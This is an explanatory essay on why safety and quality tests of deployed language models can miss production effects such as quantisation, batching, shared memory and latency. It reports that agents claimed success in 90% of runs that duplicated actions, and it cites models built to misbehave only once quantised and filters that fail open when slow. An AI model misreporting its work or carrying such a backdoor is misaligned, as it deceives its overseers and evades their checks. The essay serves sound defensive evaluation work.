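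Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, then checked whether they would continue it. The original models and their main 8-bit copies received different labels on 3% to 10% of requests (the discordance rate), but the share of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points because the differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled. Adding the discordance rate to the test failure rate would therefore give a far too pessimistic bound for these models. Comparing the harmful-reply rates of the originals and copies directly is more informative, though samples of this size can't support a claim about rare harm.

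At 4 bits the effects are larger and harder to predict. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the quality score stayed within two points of the original or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods that use sample data to choose the rounded values. The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. That score measures how closely a text resembles a reference answer, so the rise may be due more to how quality was measured than to any improvement in the model.

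The drops in refusal look real. A second language model relabelled 11,470 of the replies. Its labels matched the first model's on about 90% of them, and the drops still appeared in all nine cases. Human graders did not check the labels. Another family of formats, GGUF, was much steadier at 5 to 8 bits, where the refusal rate measured by the judging model changed by no more than 3 points.

Four-bit quantisation can also make a model refuse more. In *Measurement Artifacts*, moving from 16 bits to 4 bits raised the rate of refusing harmless requests by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average across models hardly changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%, so a company relying on it would have badly misjudged the effect on either model.

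Kaya also found shifts in opposite directions. With the forced start, the main 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The rise was 19 points when measured by human labels, but the interval ran from 6 to 33 and Kaya was the only labeller. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0% for the original. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not simply become better at spotting harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

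These studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B had refusal rates more than 20 points below the original's. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change, and Kaya's GPTQ copy complied slightly less. Kadadekar tested direct harmful requests, while Kaya used jailbreaks. The copies also differed, and Kaya's main experiment suggests that this difference alone could explain the opposite results.

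Kaya asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have shifted the models in the same way. A quantised weight matrix is W + E, where W is the original matrix and E is its 4-bit rounding error. Kaya built copies that added a shuffled version of E, or random noise of equal size, to W. Six such copies shifted each model's harmful replies by about a point on average, although single copies of Llama moved by up to 7 points in either direction. Kaya then scaled the error by a factor a, giving W + aE. Reversing the error (a = −1) reversed the direction of the estimated shift, and doubling it made the shift larger. The pattern of rounding errors therefore seems to matter more than their size. But six random copies are a small sample, and for Llama the shuffled errors alone produced about half the real shift.

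This would explain why ordinary quality checks miss the change. With half the real compression error, Llama assigned almost the same probability to reference text as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format, did not significantly shift either of the two models Kaya tested it on. But the number of bits did not predict the result, so a developer has to compare each compressed copy with its original.

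The choice of prompts affects that comparison. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found that quantising a small decision-making model mostly flipped decisions where the model had only a slight preference. Such decisions made up only 4% of items from the model's own family of tasks but 59% of items in public test sets, and the same quantisation flipped more decisions on the public sets. A developer who compares the original and quantised copies on requests with obvious answers may see few flips in testing and many more in production.

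Deliberate tampering is also a risk. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantised. A clean test of the full-precision model doesn't rule out this kind of tampering.

### Anthropic's three faults

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three. In August 2025, three overlapping faults degraded Claude's replies. One fault was a routing error, which affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in its worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service the peak was 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a test through one provider would have been weak evidence about another.

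On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

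The last fault began with numerical precision. Claude's sampling software chooses only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 99% or 99.9%. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format (BF16), but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to a 32-bit format (FP32) to save time. The most probable token could then differ from one step to another.

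As a simplified example of how a token can be lost this way, suppose the highest token probability is 0.604, which BF16 rounds up to about 0.6055. If a later step works in FP32 and keeps only tokens with a probability of at least that rounded value, it rejects the token that set the threshold. If that token was "Sorry", the start of a refusal, the assistant may begin reproducing the novel instead.

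The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding another error, in the approximate "top-k" operation that the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation returned completely wrong results, although it was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely tokens. Whether the error appeared also depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

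Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on that model on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching problems, and on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the error there. It then switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some other steps to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. The fix could slightly change which tokens were candidates for sampling, and Anthropic advised that in rare cases users might need to adjust their settings.

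The company had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It says these checks fell short because it relied on noisy evaluations and because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. The early routing error was also hard to detect because it affected only 0.8% of requests. If misrouting cut the success rate of those requests by 50 points, the average would fall by only 0.4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' scores vary between runs by a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting the drop would take about 220 runs before the change and 220 after it. In the worst hour, the average would have fallen by 8 points, enough to show up in a single pair of runs, but only if the test requests went through the same routing at that time.

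Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so user complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not at first connect them to that day's routine load-balancing change.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and it added a pre-release check for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems, where they may run on the same servers that handle users' requests. Its account gives no overall measure of how far quality fell and reports no effect on refusals, so the size of any safety effect is unknown.

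## Concurrency: requests processed together

The fault that made Anthropic's software drop the most probable token appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. Even without a fault, the load from other users can change one user's reply. A test that sends one request at a time to a quiet server misses these effects, as well as what happens when several users' sessions read and change the same data.

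### How a server forms a batch

A chip can process many requests together in little more time than it needs for one, so servers group them. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, called continuous or dynamic batching.

Suppose the request for the novel arrives at noon, while the server is writing replies to 31 other people. The server first runs the whole prompt through the model, saves the intermediate results and produces the first token. The request then joins the group, and at each step the model writes one more token for every request in it. When a reply ends, its request leaves the group, and the server can add a new one before the next step. The group may have 32 requests at one token and 25 a few tokens later. If the same request arrived at three in the morning, it might run alone from start to finish.

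The number of requests processed together changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two processors. With only one row, the software splits it to use both processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right. Rounding can make the two sums differ slightly.

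The content of other users' requests normally doesn't affect the model's output, because those requests change only how the software divides the work. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. Some 8-bit systems choose one scale for the whole batch as they run, so a large value in one user's request can make the rounding coarser for everyone in the batch.

Xin and colleagues also found that the prefix cache matters. This cache stores the server's work on the opening of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way, which changes how the software groups later sums. A tester who repeats a prompt may therefore be testing the cached computation from the second try onwards, while a customer with a new question gets the uncached one.

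### Why replies vary at temperature 0

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains that the calculations behind a model's next token typically don't add up results in whatever order a chip's threads finish, though some programs do. The random order of threads is therefore mostly not why replies vary at temperature 0, although it is a common explanation. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time. But when it multiplied one row of a matrix alone, and then the same row as part of a 2,048-row matrix, the answers differed by as much as 1,669, in sums with terms of up to a million.

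A server that receives the same requests, grouped in the same way, therefore gives the same replies. But each user controls only one of those requests. The batch size and the rounding vary with the load from everyone else, so the replies look random to the user. If the company sends its 500 harmful requests one at a time to an idle server, every batch has one member and every rerun should give the same 500 replies, but the replies may vary between reruns once customers are also using the server.

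The lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so the number of different replies doesn't show how often load makes an answer wrong.

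Xin and colleagues measured how load affects replies, using larger models than most such studies. They ran the 1,319 school math problems of the GSM8K test through SGLang at temperature 0 under three loads: eight requests at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. The text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's replies changed with the load on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Each model's accuracy moved by only 0.3 points, so the changed answers largely cancelled out.

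### The batch-invariant remedy and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab's fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires rewriting normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which each new token draws on the earlier ones).

Attention is the hardest of the three operations to make batch-invariant. Suppose the model has to sum over 1,000 earlier tokens. Ordinary software splits the sum into as many pieces as will keep the chip busy, which might be four pieces of 250 under one load and a different number under another. The batch-invariant version fixes the length of each piece instead. With a length of 256, the sum always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Once the lab had replaced all three operations, its 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

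The fixed order is often slower. For 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard version of the serving program vLLM took 26 seconds. The lab's version took 55 seconds, or 42 after the lab improved the attention step. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's version, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be much greater with larger models and heavier loads. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut the number of tokens served per second by up to 74%. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

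Operators still have to switch these modes on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists its mode as disabled by default. Once it is on, a fixed seed makes replies repeatable even above temperature 0. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta feature. The mode at first required recent Nvidia data-centre chips, but now also runs on older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel.

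Researchers have found faster methods. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries so that the chip always divides the work the same way. This method served 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it wastes computation when few requests are active. Xin and colleagues hold constant only the few software choices that depend on the batch, which takes 4% to 17% longer per token than standard processing.

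A company that relies on batch invariance should check it on its own machines. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first version of batch invariance with several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their hardware. A later account by a software developer, monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that requires identical output with batch invariance on. The test failed intermittently on one type of Nvidia chip and passed on other hardware.

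As with FP32, a company that switches the mode on only for its tests removes the very variation that its customers will meet.

### Does batching change refusals?

The same rounding that harmlessly changes a word in a biography could turn a refusal into compliance. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for such flips in four studies, all at temperature 0.

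The local study covered 31,410 scored replies from three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Kadadekar sent the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32 and compared the replies' labels. Some prompts tested safety, using harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that invite biased answers. The others tested capability, meaning knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, to show how much batching changes answers in general. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%, which suggested that batching affects safety more.

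Most of the apparent flips were scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 candidates and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In many of the rest, the model had refused both times in different words, and the automatic scorer had missed one of the refusals. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%. Seventeen flips in 31,410 replies would be only 0.05%, so the 0.16% must use a smaller denominator, which the paper doesn't state.

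The greater effect on safety disappeared in a larger study of 15 models and 127,224 records, where safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Flip rates varied much more between models than between the two kinds of prompt, with safety flip rates from 0.00% to 2.39%. These rates come from automatic scoring without the manual correction. If 73% of the flips were scoring errors, as in the local study, the highest rate would fall to about 0.6%.

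The method used to train a model to behave safely didn't predict its flip rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a link. How often the model's text changed at all between batch sizes was a better predictor (a correlation of 0.91), and developers can check this with little effort.

In a third study, Kadadekar tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. Across 14,250 records there was no overall effect, but the study could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had run together. If the rest ran separately, a 10-point effect among the confirmed cases would appear as about 2 points overall, too small for the study to detect. Of the 31 flips, 28 went from safe to unsafe. In the 15-model study, by contrast, more flips went from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance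 (81). The direction therefore seems to depend on the models and the set-up.

Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the local study and reran them on one type of chip, first with standard vLLM and then in its batch-invariant mode. Standard vLLM flipped 22 labels, while the batch-invariant mode flipped none and changed no text. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused these flips. The 22 in 55 doesn't measure how common flips are, because Kadadekar chose prompts whose labels had already changed.

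Kadadekar is the sole author of all this work and was the only person to review the 63 candidates. The local study and the batch-invariant test used the same three small models, so the 0.16% figure may not apply to a large hosted model. Kadadekar considers quantisation a much bigger risk to refusals than batching and advises developers to check it first. The large drops in refusal that Kadadekar found in some quantised models support this advice.

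### When 0.16% matters

Suppose the company takes 0.16% as the discordance rate between its quiet test server and its busy production servers. If it claims that the assistant fails on at most 5% of harmful requests, and its tests found 4%, flips could raise the rate to at most 4.16%, so batching has a negligible effect on that claim. But if the company claims at most one failure in 10,000, the discordance rate is 16 times the claimed failure rate, and even a test with no failures could not support the claim.

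Flips in opposite directions partly cancel. If flips divided between the two directions as they did in the 15-model study, a flip rate of 0.16% would lower the failure rate by about 0.05 percentage points. If they divided as in the co-batching study, the same flip rate would raise the failure rate by about 0.13 percentage points.

For the stricter claim, however, flips in opposite directions can't cancel much, because a flip towards refusal is possible only on a request that failed in the test. If the assistant failed on one request in 10,000, such flips can lower the failure rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so nearly all of a 0.16% flip rate would be new failures. But an assistant that refuses so reliably probably has few borderline requests, so its flip rate may be far lower than that of Kadadekar's small models.

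The company can find out only by measuring. Even 30,000 pairs without a flip would use up the whole 0.01% margin, so the company would do better to score replies under production load directly, mixing the test requests into realistic background traffic and logging which requests shared a batch. Alternatively, it could use batch-invariant mode in both environments and verify that the mode works. Load would then no longer affect the replies, so the company could test on a quiet server with the same hardware and software.

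### Sessions that share data

Batching normally keeps the contents of users' requests separate, but the application around the model can mix them when sessions share a memory, a cache, an account or a set of files.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues. They gave an agent a pooled memory with entries from several synthetic users, and its searches returned one user's entries during another user's session. Any one of three changes blocked the leak: a separate store for each user, a search filter on the owner of each entry, or an ownership check before the results reached the model. A test with one user could not have found the fault, because every entry in the store would have belonged to that user.

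A cache of finished replies can fail in the same way. If the company's cache looks up replies by the question alone, the second customer to ask "What is my balance?" gets the first customer's answer.

Information can pass between sessions even if they don't overlap in time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that serves a research group. It learns one scientist's preferred methods, writes them into shared notes and later reveals that scientist's unpublished work to a colleague who asks what the group is doing. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that corrupt entries in a shared memory can also spread faster than safety checks on individual agents can catch them, because each agent treats the memory as reliable.

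Other faults depend on timing. In a race condition, the result depends on the order in which simultaneous sessions act. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a common form in which two agents read the same version of a record, each prepares a valid change, and both save without rereading the record. The later save silently overwrites the earlier one.

Suppose a couple share an account with £100 of credit and are both talking to the company's assistant at the same time. Each session reads the balance as £100. One spends £60 and saves a balance of £40, then the other spends £70 and saves a balance of £30. Each session would have been correct on its own, but the couple have spent £130 and the account still shows £30 of credit.

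*Position* (2026), a paper on systems with several agents, argues that such faults become more likely because models take so long to respond. If other sessions change a record at random times, at an average rate λ, and an agent takes time t between reading the record and saving it, the chance that the record changes in between is

1 − exp(−λt).

If changes occur once every ten minutes on average, the chance that one occurs during a run is about 0.002% for an ordinary program that takes a hundredth of a second and 9.5% for an agent that takes a minute. With a single tester, the rate of changes, λ, is zero, so the chance is also zero however many times the tester repeats the test.

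Databases have long had ways to prevent races. Locking makes other sessions wait until the first has finished, while optimistic control lets them all proceed and rejects any work that relied on outdated data. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that neither suits agents well, partly because agents read much more than they rely on. For example, an agent that had scanned a log file would conflict with every session that added a line to it, even if the new lines didn't affect its plan.

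To find these faults, the company needs at least two test accounts. It can put a distinctive fact in each, run sessions on both, and search the replies and saved records for facts from the wrong account. Races may be too rare to appear by chance, so the testers should force them by pausing one session after it has read a record, letting another session change the record, and then resuming the first. They should check the result in the database, because both sessions may report success even if the record is wrong.

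## Latency, time limits and computing resources

Heavy load also increases a service's latency, the time between a request and its response. Extra latency is an annoyance for someone reading a chat reply, but it can change the outcome of an agent's task, because slow calls time out and web pages change while the model is still processing where to click.

### One refund at two speeds

Suppose the company lets its assistant issue refunds, and a customer asks for £20 back. If a tool doesn't respond within three seconds, the harness returns a timeout error to the model. The system prompt requires the model to check the list of past refunds before repeating a refund. That check takes 0.2 seconds, and each of the model's decisions takes 0.5 seconds.

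In the test environment, a refund call takes 200 milliseconds. The service records the refund and confirms it, and the assistant tells the customer. In production the service is busy, and the same call takes four seconds.

| Time | Event | Refunds on record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The assistant requests a £20 refund | 0 |
| 3.0 s | The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout | 0 |
| 3.5 s | The assistant asks for the list of refunds | 0 |
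| 3.7 s | The list comes back empty | 0 |
| 4.0 s | The service completes the first request | 1 |
| 4.2 s | The assistant requests the refund again | 1 |
| 7.2 s | The harness reports a second timeout | 1 |
| 7.7 s | The assistant asks for the list again | 1 |
| 7.9 s | The list shows one refund | 1 |
| 8.2 s | The service completes the second request | 2 |
| 8.4 s | The assistant tells the customer that £20 is on its way | 2 |

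The assistant checked before it retried and again before it replied, but the customer still received £40. A tester who inspected the database at eight seconds would have found exactly one refund, so testers have to wait until every outstanding request has finished.

Repeating the test at 200 milliseconds would never reveal this fault. A test at the average production latency could miss it too, because only slow calls trigger it. If 1% of refund calls take four seconds and an agent makes ten of them in one job, the chance of at least one slow call is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. This assumes slow calls occur independently, but in practice they probably cluster at busy times.

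### Retries and duplicate actions

When the first list came back empty, the service might have lost the request, still been working on it, or issued the refund but not yet updated the list. As Liu, Liu and Lu explain in *RetryBench* (2026), a plain retry is right only if the service lost the request; otherwise it creates a duplicate. A test that simulates timeouts by discarding requests would therefore give full marks to an agent that always retries. Liu and colleagues instead score each decision against all three possibilities.

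Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often AI agents duplicate actions. Nine models carried out office tasks, such as billing customers and announcing software releases, on simulated services that developed faults at chosen moments. The agents were instructed to perform every action exactly once. When the service carried out a request but its confirmation did not arrive, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Agents reported success in 90% of all runs that produced a duplicate.

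These percentages apply only after a fault has occurred. If one request in 1,000 timed out while still in progress, a 56% duplicate rate would mean about one duplicate per 1,800 requests. The company would have to measure the rate of such timeouts in production.

Checking can even give false confidence. The strongest models duplicated 28% of actions they could look up in an up-to-date list, but only 13% of actions they could not look up, where they usually asked a human operator. Li proves that no amount of checking is enough unless the agent knows the longest time a request can remain in progress. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as if the request were lost. An agent that eventually retries lost requests will therefore also retry any request that is delayed longer than the agent waits.

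Waiting works when delays are short and predictable. With the 90-second delay, software that waited two minutes before checking ended with the right number of actions in 99% of runs. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right number in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with each request. The service acts at most once on each key and returns the original result if the key appears again. In the refund example, the second request would have carried the first request's key, so the service would not have issued a second refund. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate across a range of faults fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request created a duplicate.

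However, the agent must reuse the right key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and a useless second one. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models reused the valid key every time. The study covers only four software tasks, but it suggests that the harness should choose the key.

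*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key that software calculates from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and the current time period. If a harness recalculated that key for each attempt, a slow call could push the retry into the next time period, and its key would no longer match the original.

Some client libraries (ready-made code that connects a program to a service) automatically retry failed calls without reporting the retries to the model. When Li added retries of this kind, the share of runs with exactly the right actions fell from 72% to 50%. A company that tests its agent without such a library and ships it with one would overestimate the agent's reliability.

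An agent can also fail by giving up too soon. *WAREX* (2025) added network errors to WebArena, a test of web tasks. The success rate fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, and agents often declared the task impossible straight away. Better instructions raised the rate to 7.1%.

### Acting on an old view of the page

Even when every call succeeds, a slow agent may act on outdated information. A web agent usually reads the page or takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, and clicks several seconds later. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes home page, where an advert can load during that delay and cover the spot the agent means to click.

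Jiang and colleagues tested how ten open-source agents handled changes that happened before they could act, using nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one case, an agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked. In another, a login code expired before the agent could submit it. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that clicked on a named page element often coped when the layout moved, while those that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever had moved there. Neither method helped with changed prices or expired codes. The changes on the purpose-built pages followed a fixed schedule, so the results show that agents can fail when a page changes before they act, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

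Their remedy records changes to the page while the model is thinking and cancels the click if it finds any. This shortens the risky period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but it could repeatedly stop the agent on a page with constantly changing adverts. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check for desktop programs that takes a fresh screenshot just before each click and tries to ignore harmless changes such as a blinking cursor.

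None of these failures appear in test environments that pause while the model thinks. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) measured the effect by running 100 small visual games at different speeds. In one game, the player types a code on a keyboard that keeps rotating. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused until the model acted.

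A paused test can also lead a company to choose the wrong settings. With the games paused, Astra's pass rate was 58% at its low reasoning setting, 17 points lower than at its highest. At normal speed, its pass rate was 8% at the low setting and 9% at the highest, while the cost per attempt was $2.76 at the low setting and $4.50 at the highest. Letting Astra write its own scripts raised its pass rate at normal speed from 9% to 31%, because a script could find a moving key and click it within 200 milliseconds.

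Latency can also reverse the ranking of two models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused while the models responded. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Speed alone was not enough for a high score, since no model averaged more than 16.6 without further coaching.

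Pan and colleagues also distinguish response latency from the age of an action, which is the time between the agent observing the game and its action taking effect. In one game of Snake, the model took 824 milliseconds to reply, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The model chose a turn that was safe for the position it had observed, but the snake had moved on by the time the turn took effect, and it soon ran into an obstacle. Response latency alone can therefore understate how out of date an action is, especially if the action then waits in a queue.

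A simulator that normally freezes while the model runs can still reproduce these effects. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025) advances the simulation after each decision by the number of frames that would have passed in that time. At 30 frames per second, a four-second decision advances it by 120 frames. A company could calculate the number of frames from delays recorded in production instead of those on its test machine.

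Voice agents work under similar time pressure. In *τ-Voice* (2026), GPT-5 completed 85% of customer-service tasks by text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clear audio. This gap doesn't measure the effect of delay, because the simulated customer did not run in real time and speech adds difficulties of its own. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) separately measures the time to the first speech, the first tool call and the actual answer. This matters because an agent can quickly say "Let me check on that" and still leave the caller waiting.

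### Memory, processing power and time

Coding agents usually work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own resource limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, recommends how much memory and processing power to allow for each task. When Anthropic ran it, the scores didn't match those on the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it briefly.

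Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strictest setting to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

The effect of extra resources changed at about three times the recommended level. Between 1× and 3×, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but success rates stayed within the noise (p = 0.40). Most of the agents that had crashed were not on course to solve the task anyway. Between 3× and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points and success rose by almost 4 points. Even if every agent saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The rest must have come from tasks that agents had previously failed without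 an infrastructure error.

Extra resources above 3× made the tasks easier. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works on a machine with plenty of memory but runs out of memory on a small one before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The resource setting therefore affects which AI model looks better.

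The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory. On Terminal-Bench, the effect had the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the resource settings match.

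A company that tests its agent without resource limits but deploys it in small containers will overestimate how well it performs in production. A test for dangerous capabilities can underestimate a model, because tight limits may stop it from doing something it could do on an attacker's larger machine.

Anthropic noticed anecdotally that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because traffic affects API latency, but it has not measured the effect. It recommends that outside testers, who can't reserve hardware as a model's developer can, spread their runs over several times and days.

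Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. That model used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The maintainers also require new runs after any change to an agent's resources, because rescoring the old ones is not enough.

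A benchmark with generous time limits measures more cleanly what a model can do, but its results provide little evidence about a service with a tight deadline. Suppose the company stops each session after five minutes, and a job takes 40 tool calls with four seconds of reasoning before each. If each call takes 200 milliseconds, the job finishes in 168 seconds. If each call takes four seconds, the job needs 320 seconds, so the session ends before the job is finished, even if no single call times out.

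### Safeguards that run out of time

If a classifier that screens prompts and replies for harmful content is slow, the service can wait, block the message or let it through unchecked. On a quiet test server the classifier always finishes in time, so the test never shows which of these happens.

If the content filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* and an earlier page, *Content filtering*. The response carries the usual success code, and only an error entry in the filter results shows that no check took place. By contrast, *PolicyGuard* (2026), a tool that stops programmers from sending confidential data to coding assistants, blocks the prompt if its classifier hasn't returned a result within ten seconds, on the reasoning that a leak is permanent and a false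 alarm is only a nuisance.

Suppose the company's model gives a harmful reply to 1% of harmful requests, and its filter catches 99% of those replies when it has time. In a quiet test, 0.01% of harmful requests get a harmful answer. If the production filter misses its deadline on 2% of requests and the service lets those replies through, the rate becomes

0.01 × (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 0.03%,

three times the test figure. If the service blocks them instead, the rate stays at about 0.01%, but 2% of all customers get an error.

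The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to be late on harmful and harmless replies. Very long inputs could break this assumption, since they may take longer to check, and an attacker could send them on purpose.

Waiting has a cost that grows quickly under load. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence as the model writes it. For a reply of N tokens in M sentences, with a model that writes v tokens per second and a check that takes D seconds, stopping after every sentence adds MD seconds. Checking each sentence while the model writes the next adds only

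(M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(Mv)) + D.

The average reply in *SentGuard* has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, pausing for each check adds about 0.6 seconds to the reply, and checking while the model keeps writing adds 0.04. If load made each check ten times slower, the delays would be 5.8 and 2.8 seconds. An operator might then set a deadline for the checks, or show text before its check is complete. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) considers systems that show text early, where a slower filter lets more tokens reach the user before its decision takes effect. At 50 tokens per second, a filter that takes 360 milliseconds would let through about 18 more tokens.

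Some developers measure their filters under load. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) had a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of checks. As traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests per second, the time within which 90% of checks finished stayed between 57 and 61 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the filter meets its target at up to 50 requests per second, but it gives no figure for the slowest tenth of checks, which are the most likely to miss a deadline.

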